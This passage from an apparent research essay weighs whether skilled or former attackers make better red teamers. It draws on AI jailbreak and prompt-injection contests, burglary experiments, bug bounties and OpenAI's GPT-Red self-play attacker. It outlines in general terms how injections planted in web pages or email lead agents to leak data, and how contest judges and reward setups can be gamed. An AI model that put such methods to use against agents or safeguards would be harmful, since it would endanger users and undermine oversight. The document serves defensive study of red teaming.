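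An older study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), used hired testers instead of contestants. Anthropic recruited 324 American crowdworkers, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and asked them to get an AI assistant to say harmful things. About 50 of them carried out some 80% of the 38,961 attacks, an average of more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30.

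### More attempts or better ones

Dziemian and colleagues write that "a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influence the results" of their contest. The figures they publish certainly show that a small number of people influenced the results, but whether those people were skilled is less clear. If the same 50 people led on attempts and on successes, the totals divide like this:

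| | Top 50 entrants | Other 414 entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 239,000 | about 32,600 |
| Attempts per person | about 4,780 | about 79 |
| Successes | about 7,610 | about 1,040 |
| Successes per person | about 152 | about 2.5 |
| Success rate per attempt | 3.2% | 3.2% |

On these figures, the leaders succeeded 60 times as often as the rest because they tried 60 times as often. Dziemian and colleagues do not say whether the 50 entrants with the most attempts were also the 50 with the most successes, but part of the conclusion holds even if they were different people. The 50 most successful entrants had 88% of the successes, so the 50 busiest, who made 88% of the attempts, had at most that share of the successes. Their combined success rate was therefore no better than average. The 50 most successful made at most 88% of the attempts, so their combined success rate was at least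 average. If the two groups differ much, some of the most successful entrants were considerably better than average per try.

A success rate is also a rough measure of skill when people choose their own targets. Someone who attacked only Opus and succeeded in 1% of attempts did twice as well as the field did on that model, while someone who succeeded in 5% of attempts on Gemini did worse than the field. In a table that combined the models, the second person would look five times better. Successful attacks on harder models are also more useful to a company. Dziemian and colleagues reran 44 of the attacks that had beaten Opus, and they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks they reran from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus.

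Ganguli and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning models to workers at random. They estimated how effective each worker was separately from how much the worker produced. Their statistical model predicted how harmful the assistant's worst reply in a conversation would be, allowing for the assistant's size and safety training, how harmful the worker's goal was, and the platform the worker came from. They treated any remaining tendency to draw more or less harmful replies than average as the worker's effectiveness. Some workers were clearly more effective than average and others clearly less so. The paper plots effectiveness and output in separate charts, so a reader cannot tell whether the workers who produced the most were also the most effective.

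This is good evidence that people differ in ability, though the measure was imprecise. Ganguli and colleagues scored the replies with software they had trained on the crowdworkers' own opinions of which replies were more harmful. Human ratings were not much help as a check, because when reviewers rated the success of a sample of 1,000 attacks, their agreement with one another and with the original attackers was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

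*LLMail-Inject* (2025), which covers another contest, counts the submissions each team made before its first success. On the first level, against a defence based on a text classifier, the average was 157, plus or minus 669. Luck would account for some of that spread. If every team had the same chance *p* of succeeding on each try, the number of failures before the first success would have an average of (1 − *p*)/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*. These are almost equal when *p* is small, but the spread here was more than four times the average. Some teams therefore needed far fewer tries than others for reasons other than luck, such as better methods or learning faster from failures. On the fourth level, against the same defence, the average was 55, plus or minus 74, which is much closer to what luck would produce, perhaps because fewer weak teams succeeded there or because everyone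 had learned what worked. The count leaves out teams that never succeeded, so the full range of ability was probably wider.

The HackerOne contest provides the clearest comparison because everyone faced the same final task. Of the 123 people who had solved all ten other tasks, 72 also solved the last one. Of the remaining 94 active players, half never tried it and only two solved it. Among those who tried, the success rate was 59% in the first group and about 4% in the second. Differences in available time might explain the gap, because a person with a free week could both finish the early tasks and keep working on the hard one.

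Bozdemir and colleagues describe "a core of elite players" and a long tail of less experienced ones, but the elite group was rather large, since more than half of the active players solved at least ten of the 11 tasks. This is encouraging for recruiters, because ordinary jailbreaking ability seems common among people who enter such contests, and a single difficult task was enough to separate the capable players further.

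### Flaws that nobody else found

A tester with an average success rate could still be irreplaceable if their few successes exposed weaknesses that everyone else had missed. The best evidence that such testers exist comes from Dziemian and colleagues, who searched for universal attacks, meaning nearly identical texts that worked in at least three scenarios. They found five families of these attacks. Four of the families each had a single author, a different entrant each time, and nine people contributed to the fifth. The largest family, all by one person, contained 63 attacks and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

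That person was valuable, but a family of similar texts is different from a flaw, because somebody else may have exploited the same weakness in different words. Dziemian and colleagues used AI models to sort all the attempts by general tactic, and the tactic behind the largest family appeared in more than 9,000 of them. Those attempts succeeded 3.7% of the time, barely above the contest's overall rate of 3.2%, so that person had written an unusually good version of a common tactic.

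While Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers carried out nearly 39,000 attacks, Anthropic employees tested the models informally and found types of successful attack that appear nowhere in the crowdworkers' data. So a few well-chosen people can find flaws that a large crowd misses. But these employees worked on the models, and the paper doesn't indicate that they had a history of breaking other people's systems. Their success supports giving testers inside knowledge at least as much as it supports hiring talented outsiders.

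The published shares allow a rough estimate of what Gray Swan would have missed without its top 50 contestants, assuming that nobody else behaved differently and that the top 50 had the same 88% share of successes on every model. Entrants succeeded about 1,670 times against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the others would still have had about 200 successes, probably enough to show that Gemini was vulnerable in most of the 37 scenarios. Against Opus 4.5, entrants succeeded only about 60 times, which leaves seven successes for the others. Seven successes can expose at most seven scenarios, so the others would have missed at least six of the 13 in which Opus failed. The loss could easily have been greater, since the top 50's share may have been higher on Opus, the hardest model to break.

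Most of that loss comes from removing 239,000 attempts, though, and a company could replace those. If it paid 50 ordinary entrants to make as many attempts as the leaders had, and they kept succeeding 3.2% of the time, it would get about as many successes as before. It might not get the same flaws, because the replacements might never write anything like the largest universal family, although several of them might also do so quickly.

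To find out, someone would need to know who broke which model in which scenario, and which successes relied on the same weakness. They could then delete one person's entries and see which flaws were no longer found. A contestant with 500 successes might have found only flaws that others also found, while someone with a single success might have found the only way into a particular model. Dziemian and colleagues gave the full contest data to the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI. If those records keep each entrant's attempts together, the two institutes could already do this analysis.

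### Prizes, free time and borrowed methods

Contest results also reflect what the organisers pay for. Zou and colleagues' contest divided $171,800 among people who broke the most targets, or broke them fastest or first. An entrant who found one working attack could therefore earn more by adapting it to the next scenario than by looking for a different flaw. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, but a copy with a few words changed still counted as a new success.

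Some people also satisfied the judges without achieving what the organisers wanted. In one of Zou and colleagues' scenarios, entrants had to make an agent write in French against its instructions, and the automatic judge accepted an answer that repeated the word "week-end" a hundred times. Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers had similar incentives. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Some reused one sentence as a template, swapping in different words, and could be among the project's most productive workers while contributing very little.

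Free time probably explains a good deal as well. The busiest 50 people in Dziemian and colleagues' contest averaged more than 200 attempts a day, which is hard to fit around a full-time job. In the HackerOne logs, much of the apparent difference between fast and slow players came from when they started playing, which a researcher could easily mistake for a difference in talent. The median time to solve a first task was 13.6 hours from the start of the contest, but about 19 minutes from when each player first opened a task.

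Entrants also borrow methods from public collections of jailbreaks and from their own earlier successes. Dziemian and colleagues point out that entrants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on others. Successes against two of the models rose sharply around the time someone discovered a widely reusable attack. Someone who copies attacks can therefore look as skilled as someone who invents them. But borrowing cannot explain the four universal attack families that each came from one person, unless those people brought their templates from elsewhere.

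*IH-Challenge* (2026), a paper on training models to resist such attacks, used a better design. Each of its 127 paid testers attacked ten assigned combinations of system and task, so nobody could improve their record by choosing easy targets. Usually 17 people attacked each combination. The experimenters used the results to compare models. Testers succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one. The same design could compare testers if everyone also had the same number of hours.

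Most tests by professionals have lacked a comparison group. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, seven experts from a specialist company spent 144 hours writing attacks, at a cost of about $20,000. They wrote 2,894, of which 386, or 13%, worked on at least one model. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 3% in Gray Swan's contests, because the experts could test each attack on several models and in two formats and needed only one success, whereas each contest attempt targeted only one model. The study would have been much more useful to recruiters if seven capable amateurs had spent the same 144 hours on the same targets.

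Even when testers attack the same target, their measured success can depend on how the outputs are scored. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 papers on red teaming and applies eight methods of judging harm to the same model outputs. The choice of method and cutoff changed the attack success rate and, in one comparison, which model seemed more robust. The experiments covered only two models and two types of attack, but they are reason enough not to rank testers by success rates from different studies.

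None of these studies compares people who have attacked systems without permission with people who have not. Contest organisers know how many times an entrant succeeded but generally not where the entrant learned the skill. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic asked applicants to a bounty programme for its safety filters about their experience. The options were newcomer, part-timer or hobbyist, and full-time bounty hunter, and a person with a history of unauthorised attacks could have chosen any of them. There is fair evidence that some people are much better than others at breaking models, but these contests provide no evidence that former attackers are better than equally practised people who kept to the rules. A company that wants the best contestants can recruit from the leaderboard, and would learn nothing more about their skill by asking whether they had ever been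 banned.

### Harms that a skilled jailbreaker may not notice

Contest organisers decide in advance what counts as a failure, and contestants have little reason to look for anything else. Testers with a freer choice tend to concentrate on a few subjects. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, compared conversations from Ganguli and colleagues' project at Anthropic, a public contest at the hacker convention DEF CON and the study's own red team with conversations in which real users had reported a chatbot for unwanted behaviour. It sorted them all into 20 groups by subject. Anthropic's crowdworkers had concentrated on help with malicious acts and on explicit stories, and the DEF CON contestants on passwords, personal data and how the model was trained.

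About 44% of the conversations that real users reported fell into two groups, one on advice and recommendations and the other on images and software. Fewer than 1% of the red teams' conversations (100 out of 11,626) did. Some of this difference is harmless, because users report a chatbot for being useless as well as for being dangerous, and Weidinger and colleagues' testers could not upload files as ordinary users can. But all three red teams nearly ignored bad advice, which can do serious damage.

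Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people are better at finding harms aimed at their own group. Their 227 testers held 8,360 conversations with a model. When the task was to make it produce hate speech or stereotypes about people of a particular race or gender, about half the attackers belonged to that group. Members were not significantly better at getting the model to misbehave. But when people judged the results, members of the group under attack decided the model had broken its rules in 45% of conversations, compared with 39% for outsiders. (The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but the 39% in its table is closer to the 41% it reports for each of the two rules separately.) Members were particularly likely to object when a reply alluded to their group indirectly or used a "positive" stereotype.

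The difference was statistically significant for hate speech but not for stereotypes, so the result is modest. It does suggest that a red team could have its best attackers test the model and ask people from the groups concerned to judge the model's responses.

In a more recent study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 members of affected groups each had up to 45 minutes to draw harmful replies out of a model. Of their 82 attempts, 52 (63%) succeeded and 14 were ambiguous. This shows that people can find this kind of harm without an elite jailbreaker's skill, but the study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it cannot show that the participants' own experience helped them. The participants found the work demanding and often frustrating, which a company should consider before asking people to spend a working day provoking insults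 against themselves. Software that imitates such people is a poor substitute so far. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) gave an automated attacker invented identities, which made its attacks more varied, but warns that these identities fall far short of real experience and can themselves be stereotypes.

Microsoft's red team has reached similar conclusions from practice. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations by a team that began in 2018 with conventional security flaws and later took on harmful content. The team found that AI models could judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contained hate speech, but were unreliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. In several operations the red team could not assess the answers either, and had to ask subject experts. Bullwinkel and colleagues also want testers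 who know other languages and cultures. They tested a group of Microsoft models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The models' safety training had been only in English, but it carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. They do not assume that this will hold for less common languages or that every culture has the same idea of harm.

Many of the harms Microsoft's testers describe require no attack. The testers have played users who were grieving, seeking mental health advice or thinking of harming themselves, and they are working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on how to recognise a dangerous reply. In another operation, they asked an image generator for pictures of bosses and secretaries without specifying gender, repeated each request 50 times, and counted the men and women in the results. This takes patience and some awareness of bias, but no talent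 for getting past safeguards. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it.

They also report that real attackers mostly use simple techniques, which often work as well as sophisticated ones. If so, a competent tester can imitate the typical attacker well enough, and a company needs exceptional testers mainly to prepare for unusually skilled attackers. This is a company's account of its own experience, with no separate counts of the flaws that the security specialists, doctors and psychologists found. It is still better evidence than a contest about what a working red team needs, because the team had to deal with whatever was wrong with each product. One flaw it found was an out-of-date video-processing component, which had nothing to do with an AI model's behaviour.

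People skilled at jailbreaking can also find these other harms, as a contest at DEF CON in 2024 showed. The organisers gave entrants a language model and its model card, which describes the model's abilities and limitations, and asked them to find flaws that the card did not mention. The winner of the prize for best single submission, whose account CSET published, began by jailbreaking the model and earned a bounty for it. The organisers then set a harder level, which required entrants to find a substantial flaw and prove statistically that the model was prone to it.

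The winner stopped looking for ways around the safeguards and thought about which ordinary uses of the model could hurt someone. The winner tried legal advice and showed with 20 questions that the model would summarise laws that did not exist. The model card then gained a warning that the model might give professional advice by accident. Afterwards the winner argued that AI companies need subject experts, such as a panel of lawyers, to test models properly. But the winner had found this flaw after talking to an organiser and reading about common legal fallacies, which suggests that jailbreakers can find more flaws if the red team tells them what else to look for.

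## What former attackers have contributed to computer security and fraud prevention

The AI contests provided no way to compare former attackers with other testers, but criminologists have compared burglars with people who have never burgled a house. An employer would also want to know whether lawful training could have taught the burglars' skills, and whether those skills help anyone defend a house or a computer, but there is less evidence on both questions.

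### Burglars in a virtual street

In *Learning on the job* (2019), Nee, van Gelder and colleagues asked 161 people to burgle a simulated house on a laptop. They were 56 experienced burglars in British prisons, 50 prisoners with no experience of burglary, and 55 people from Portsmouth who had similar jobs and incomes but were not offenders. Participants could walk around a terrace of five houses, choose one, go in at the front or the back, and steal things by clicking on them. The software logged where they went and what they took.

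The burglars looked over the street more thoroughly. They took about as long as the other groups but covered an average of 115 metres before going in, compared with 95 for the other prisoners and 80 for the non-offenders. Of the burglars, 73% chose a house at the end of the terrace, which is easier to enter and leave, compared with 44% of the other prisoners and 49% of the non-offenders. Inside, the most valuable small items were a ring, a necklace and a passport, all in a jewellery box hidden in a filing cabinet. For each item, 14 or 15 burglars found it, compared with at most eight of the other prisoners and six of the non-offenders.

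Some of the other results are weaker than they look. About 52% of the burglars went in at the back, compared with 38% and 31% in the other groups. Nee and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for this difference, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, but their test statistic (a chi-square of 5.19 with two degrees of freedom) implies a p-value of about 0.075. They also argue that the burglars concentrated on the bedroom floor, where the best things were, because only the burglars spent significantly more time there than on the ground floor. But the average times they report imply that all three groups spent roughly 45% of their search on the bedroom floor.

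The burglars' average haul was worth €2,571, compared with €2,597 for the other prisoners and €2,927 for the non-offenders, differences small enough to be chance. The burglars took fewer and lighter things, worth about €171 each compared with €146 for the non-offenders. Nee and colleagues explain the similar totals by saying that the beginners grabbed televisions and computers, which a real burglar would struggle to carry down the street. That is plausible, since the simulation allowed unlimited trips to the hallway, but Nee and colleagues had expected the burglars' haul to be worth more and offered the explanation afterwards.

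The way they chose the burglars may also have made the group look more expert. To count as an expert burglar, a prisoner had to meet two of four criteria, and two of the four concerned how knowledgeably he talked about burglary during the test or in the interview after it. An experienced burglar who had learned little could therefore have been excluded. But Nee and colleagues were right not to rely on criminal records. Of their 56 burglars, 17 had no burglary convictions, so an employer searching by conviction would have missed almost a third of them.

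*New methods for examining expertise in burglars in natural and simulated environments*, a smaller study by Nee, White and colleagues, compared six former burglars with six postgraduate students in a real house lent by the police. Each burglar had committed several hundred burglaries. Participants wore head-mounted cameras and touched whatever they would have stolen. All six burglars went in and out by the back door, while all six students used the front door, in full view of the street. The burglars spent a median of 58% of their time in the areas with the most valuable goods, compared with 20% for the students. Their median haul was worth £4,875, compared with £3,945 for the students. With only 12 participants, the difference in value could easily have been due to chance, and it did not reappear in the larger study.

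The researchers had disguised the police's upstairs recording room as a music room. The burglars thought it looked odd and took only five items from it between them, while the students took 26. Burglars seem to rely heavily on routine. In interviews for Nee and Meenaghan's *Expert decision making in burglars* (2006), 45 of 50 experienced burglars described a predictable way of searching a house, and 37 described it as automatic. A burglar who needs only a few valuable things can skip a strange room, but a red team can't skip the unfamiliar parts of a system, because its employer wants to know about every way in.

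Seifried's question of why these people got caught if they were so good also applies to prison samples. Nee and colleagues point out in the larger study that police in England and Wales solved only about 17% of burglaries. A burglar with an independent 17% chance of being caught each time would have an 84% chance of being caught at least once in ten burglaries. Even a much better than average burglar would probably end up in court after several hundred. A conviction is therefore poor evidence that a prolific offender lacks skill, though by the same reasoning prisons probably hold more prolific burglars than careful ones.

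Nee has called burglars' knowledge "dysfunctional expertise". Schneier (2015), in *Measuring the Expertise of Burglars*, rejected the label and called it simply expertise. These experiments support his view that burglars have learned something about their trade, but none tested that knowledge on anything except burglary.

### Experience compared with training

People who want to hire former attackers usually have to show that the attackers would do better than trained professionals, but neither of Nee's experiments included such professionals. Logie, Wright and Decker (1992), in *Recognition memory performance and residential burglary*, compared young burglars with police officers and householders. Participants looked at photographs of houses and said which would attract a burglar, then took a surprise memory test in which the experimenters had altered some of the houses' features. The burglars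 remembered the features best, followed by the police and then the householders.

The burglars were juveniles, while the householders and police officers were adults, so the burglars may simply have had better memories. A second experiment addressed this by comparing young burglars with young offenders who had never broken into a house, and the burglars still did better. Wright, Logie and Decker's *Criminal Expertise and Offender Decision Making* (1995) found that burglars had a similar advantage over non-offenders, which sex, age, race and social class could not explain. Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that burglars learn what to notice by burgling, and that police work teaches some of the same things less well.

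Remembering a house's features doesn't show that someone can protect it. A proper test would have burglars and police officers each advise on the security of a few hundred houses, then count the break-ins. Householders can also learn what burglars know without anyone hiring a burglar. Researchers have learned from decades of interviews that burglars look for side and rear access, cover from neighbours and signs that nobody is home, and that they pay less attention to locks and alarms because people leave weak spots anyway. Nee and colleagues suggest teaching householders to think this way by letting them burgle virtual houses.

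Computer security teachers have tried teaching students to attack systems so that they will defend them better. *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education* (Mink and Greifeneder, 2010) compared an introductory course that taught attack techniques with one that concentrated on defence. The results tended to favour the attack course, but Mink conceded in a dissertation on the same work that the difference was not significant enough to settle the question and that the study needed repeating.

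Results from a larger class suggest the opposite. In *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?*, Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos studied 75 students at New York University who each wrote a program to control access to a file, then wrote attacks on one another's programs. The researchers ran each of the 325 valid attacks against all 61 working defences, for a total of 19,825 trials. The most successful student broke 92% of the defences and the least successful broke 23%. Students who submitted more attacks tended to break more defences, although most of a student's success usually came from their best single attack.

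Students who wrote good defences generally wrote good attacks too, but the reverse was not necessarily true. Hooshangi and colleagues concluded that teachers might do better to emphasise defence. Their result fits Winkler's argument that protecting a computer is the hard part, and it suggests that a red team could find capable attackers among people who build defences for a living. However, it is only a correlation in one class. Everyone wrote the defence before the attacks, and the abler students may have been better at both regardless of the order in which they learned them.

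These students had a week for each part of the assignment, whereas Nee's ex-burglars had been active for at least five years. No study here compares people with long criminal experience to people with equally long professional experience of the same kind of attack, which is the choice an employer would face. Rik Ferguson of the security company Trend Micro argued in ZDNet's *Is hiring a hacker ever a good idea?* (2018) that an employer can teach technical skills but not curiosity, tenacity and stubbornness, which he thought hackers with a shady past have clearly shown. But a student who spends every weekend on legal hacking puzzles has also shown these traits.

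### Whether prisoners are better at spotting lies

A bank that asks a convicted fraudster for advice may hope that a practised liar will recognise other people's lies. Psychologists have tested this with prisoners in general, not fraudsters in particular. The thesis *Deception detection* includes a survey of 107 prisoners, 103 prison staff and 116 students about the signs of lying. In *Imprisoned knowledge*, Granhag, Andersson and colleagues (2004) compared the same three kinds of people and found that prisoners' beliefs were less stereotyped than those of the staff or the students.

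Granhag and colleagues think the reason is feedback. Criminals more often find out whether they judged a lie correctly and whether their own lies worked, so they have more chances to correct mistaken beliefs. This is a reasonable account of how someone might learn from crime, and it implies that honest people could learn the same thing from the same feedback.

The finding is uncertain, though. *Lie-Detection Biases among Male Police Interrogators, Prisoners, and Laypersons* compared 28 interrogators, 30 prisoners and 30 members of the public. Prisoners shared the police's stereotyped beliefs about how liars behave, although they knew that lying is related to dilated pupils. They were also more modest than the interrogators, who overestimated their ability to detect lies. The prisoners rated themselves about as highly as members of the public did.

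Knowing the signs of lying may not help much in practice. When 52 prisoners and 52 students watched videotaped witnesses, the prisoners caught more of the lies but were no better at recognising the truth. They also had a marked tendency to think that people were lying. Anyone can catch more lies by calling more people liars, but in fraud work this means accusing more honest customers. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims, of which 20 are fraudulent, and a suspicious reviewer flags 70% of the fraudulent claims and half of the honest ones. The reviewer catches 14 frauds and accuses 490 honest customers. The prisoners did beat chance, which the students did not, so their results were probably not due to suspicion alone. But an insurer should check how many honest people a former fraudster accuses before concluding that the fraudster's advice is good.

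### Veterans and newcomers in bug bounties

Bug bounties provide better evidence about useful work than mock burglaries do, because companies pay only for flaws they have confirmed. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied payments from 35 public programmes on HackerOne in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016). They found that a few people in each programme found many more flaws than everyone else. They estimated that the share of bug hunters who find more than *x* flaws in one programme is proportional to *x*<sup>−1.63</sup>, so for every 43 hunters who pass some fairly high number of finds, only about one will pass ten times that number.

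Even the best hunters seem to run out of finds in any one programme. On Maillart and colleagues' figures, a hunter's tenth find in a single programme is only about 1.4% as common as a first find, compared with about 9% when finds in all programmes are counted together. Maillart and colleagues think each hunter's particular mix of skills and ways of thinking exposes certain flaws in a piece of software and is of little further use there. It is therefore better for hunters to move to another programme and for the company to bring in somebody new.

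They therefore advise companies to put more effort into recruiting new hunters than into keeping those who have done well. They also criticise Uber for designing its 2016 bounty partly as a way to select people to hire. They argue that Uber treated hunters as substitutes for one another, as if a few good employees could replace the crowd, when hunters complement each other. Hunters with no hope of a job might also stop taking part.

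This is a useful warning against replacing many hunters with a few of the best, but other explanations also fit the figures. Hunters may leave a programme because a newer one offers easier money, and Maillart and colleagues themselves found that older programmes received fewer reports when new ones opened. They also found that doubling the number of hunters went with slightly more than twice as many flaws. The extra hunters may not have caused the extra finds, because software with many flaws also attracts more hunters.

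In July 2024, Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most important systems from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) analysed 957 flaws that 487 people reported in 2023 and 2024. After the increase, reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. There was no significant rise in any kind of flaw reported to two other Google programmes, which had not changed their rewards.

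Veterans, who had submitted at least one report before the rewards increased, accounted for much of the rise in these reports and in the number of flaws found in the most important systems. The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of them found far more flaws in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. Wang and colleagues suggest that the veterans had always been able to find such flaws and now thought them worth the effort. They could not tell whether the productive newcomers were more skilled than earlier ones, worked harder for the larger rewards, or had come from other companies' programmes.

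The two studies' findings conflict less than their advice suggests. Maillart and colleagues counted every rewarded flaw, and by that measure new people matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues looked separately at the most valuable flaws, and people who already knew the programme found many of them. A company would probably want to keep its veterans on the hardest targets while regularly bringing in new people.

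Neither study recorded whether the hunters had ever attacked a system without permission. A veteran of Google's programme may have spent years attacking Google's software with the company's consent, so these results are evidence for the value of practice and familiarity with the target. They are not evidence for hiring former criminals, who may well be among both the best and the worst hunters.

### Companies that hired hackers

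Stories of individual hires are the weakest kind of evidence, but they describe what happens after the person starts work, which the experiments leave out. Mario Duarte, an administrator at Zuma, a San Francisco company that hosted shopping websites, hired a 19-year-old hacker known as Optyx. According to *Sleeping with the enemy* (Zetter, 2002), Optyx showed Duarte holes in Zuma's systems that Duarte had been sure did not exist, but Duarte spent the next couple of months losing sleep over whether Optyx would turn on him.

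Zuma then hired a second hacker at Optyx's request, but the man had personal problems and a bad attitude. When Zuma fired him, Optyx, a teenager, threatened to kill him if he took revenge. Nothing worse seems to have happened. Duarte was right about Optyx, whom he called invaluable, but he misjudged the second hacker, and Optyx's threat ended up protecting the company's servers.

The hacking group L0pht produced more lasting work. Its members wrote a well-known tool for cracking passwords and later staffed @stake, a security company in Massachusetts. One of them, Peiter Zatko, testified to Congress on computer security. Zetter adds that hackers designed many of the tools that professionals use to test networks. These tools also help attackers. A hacker called Rain Forest Puppy, who found many flaws in Microsoft's products and was on respectful terms with the company, also wrote a scanner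 that other hackers used to look for victims.

Former attackers clearly contributed to computer security, but it is harder to say that their rule-breaking made those contributions possible. Zetter describes most hackers in the industry as either reformed criminals or people who had only broken into systems, without stealing or destroying anything, and a reader can't tell from a successful tool which kind of person wrote it.

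Convicted hackers have claimed that their past made them better at security work. Ian Murphy, one of the first people convicted of a computer crime in the United States, told the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's that companies looking for security experts "are best served by hiring burglars instead of cops". Logie and colleagues' memory tests give that comparison some support, but only for actual burglars. Murphy also had a financial interest in the claim, because he ran a consulting firm that sold a reformed hacker's services.

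Charlie McMurdie, who used to run Britain's national police cyber crime unit, was less impressed by hackers. She told ZDNet that some of them are "not that clever" and that the tools for an attack are easy and cheap to buy. She thought companies would learn more by asking hackers why they hack than by hiring them for their technical ability. She may have met more of the hackers who were easy to catch, which would bias her view.

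Most employers were unwilling to hire former hackers. In 2002, according to Zetter, 43% of Australian organisations said they would hire them to help secure their networks, compared with 14% of American ones. Dr. Dobb's credited the American figure to Information Security magazine. The gap between the two countries is hard to interpret, because "former hacker" could mean either a member of L0pht or someone just out of prison. The surveys also measured employers' opinions of former hackers, not how well the hires worked out, and employers could answer without ever having met one.

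### Why success stories mislead

Dr. Dobb's named several other hackers who had gone into the security business, including Mitnick and Kevin Poulsen, who was editorial director of a security news service. A list like this suffers from survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by its visible successes. A former hacker whom nobody would hire, or who took a job and did it badly, would not have appeared on it.

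Companies' reasons for keeping quiet about bad hires make the bias worse. Suppose 100 companies each hire a former attacker, and 60 are pleased while 40 regret it. If one in ten of the pleased companies talks to a journalist, but only one in 40 of the others does, the journalist hears six success stories and one failure. Even if all seven stories are true, a reader who generalizes from them would put the success rate at about 86% instead of 60%. Ranum's point that a bad hire is hard to explain suggests that companies have a reason to hide one. Cheryl Currid, a former Coca-Cola manager who recommended hiring reformed hackers, admitted to Dr. Dobb's that it could be embarrassing.

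Selective reporting can also make former attackers look worse. Max Ray Butler, an FBI informant, made news when he was caught hacking government networks, but a former hacker who spends 20 years fixing servers does not. More anecdotes won't correct the bias in either direction. That would require comparing the work of all former attackers hired in a given year, including those who left after a month, with the work of other people hired for the same jobs.

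People's claims about their own expertise are especially hard to check. Nee and colleagues accepted prisoners' accounts of their burglaries, but then watched them search a house. An employer can similarly give a hacker a practical test. Testing a fraud adviser is more difficult, because the adviser may mainly offer stories about crimes that nobody recorded.

### Which findings might apply to AI

The burglary experiments suggest that criminal experience helps mainly with the same kind of crime. Nee's other prisoners had plenty of experience of crime, much of it violent, but were no more likely than the non-offenders to choose a house at the end of the terrace. A red team should therefore not expect someone who stole passwords or wrote a computer worm to be good at jailbreaking. A recent record of breaking AI models, such as Pliny's, is much more relevant.

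Former attackers would probably have less of an advantage over other people in AI than burglars do in burglary, because almost anyone can practise jailbreaking legally. Entrants in Gray Swan's contests could attack AI agents thousands of times with permission, whereas police officers can't break into several hundred homes for practice. Former attackers may have less to teach about models than about the criminals who misuse them, such as how those criminals buy access and what their customers will pay for. Trim, for instance, knew where to get cheap access to Claude. A company could learn such things in an interview or at a seminar on neutral ground, which Dr. Dobb's recommended as a way to use reformed hackers without letting them near the company's systems.

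Granhag's explanation about feedback applies only partly to jailbreakers. A jailbreaker learns within seconds whether a model has refused, much faster than a liar learns whether a lie has worked. But the jailbreaker may never learn whether the model's answer was correct. For example, someone who posts a model's instructions for making a poison usually hasn't tried them.

The bounty research is a reason for a red team to change its testers from time to time, since people who have already attacked a model may have used up their best ideas. The benefit could be smaller than in ordinary software, because a jailbreaker's methods can stay useful for much longer. Google's figures include each flaw only once, however many people report it, and a hunter who wants another reward has to find a different flaw. Attacks that worked on one model often work on others, so an experienced tester can start on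 a new model by trying everything that worked on the last one.

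## Whether automated attackers make skilled people unnecessary

A program could try old attacks on a new model faster than a person could, but programs used to be poor at the rest of a tester's work. In a post on its earlier research, OpenAI acknowledged that automated red teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that did not work. Scale AI, a data company, found in 2024 that people did better than the automated attackers of the time, and *The Attacker Moves Second* reported the same in October 2025. But in July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-Red had beaten people by a wide margin at prompt injection.

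### How GPT-Red learned to attack

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an attacking model, by self-play, in which it and a group of defending models improve by practising against each other. In the procedure described in the paper *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the training software gives a defender an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code. It then picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant something, such as a web page or an email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender leak private data. GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final attack.

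GPT-Red earns a reward only when the defender carries out the attack's intended action and the attack uses only what a real outsider could control. Without the second condition, GPT-Red could learn to win by changing parts of the task that an outsider couldn't reach. The defender earns its reward by resisting the attack and still finishing the user's task, so it can't win by refusing to do anything. As the defenders learn to resist one method, GPT-Red has to find another.

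When OpenAI's researchers trained the attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders with different strengths made it look for each one's weakness. The training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, in which the model learns from rewards. Few other organisations could afford that, so most red teams can't replace their people with their own GPT-Red.

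### What 84% against 13% means

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), compares GPT-Red with human red teamers on a replica of Gray Swan's three-week prompt injection contest. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the people in 13%. OpenAI had not used these scenarios or goals in training, so GPT-Red was not repeating answers it had learned.

The crowd's 13% success rate against GPT-5.1 seems low, since the same crowd broke even Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break in the contest, in 35% of the main scenarios. Wallace and colleagues describe the measure as an average attack success rate, so the 13% is probably an average over individual attacks, not the share of scenarios that the crowd eventually broke.

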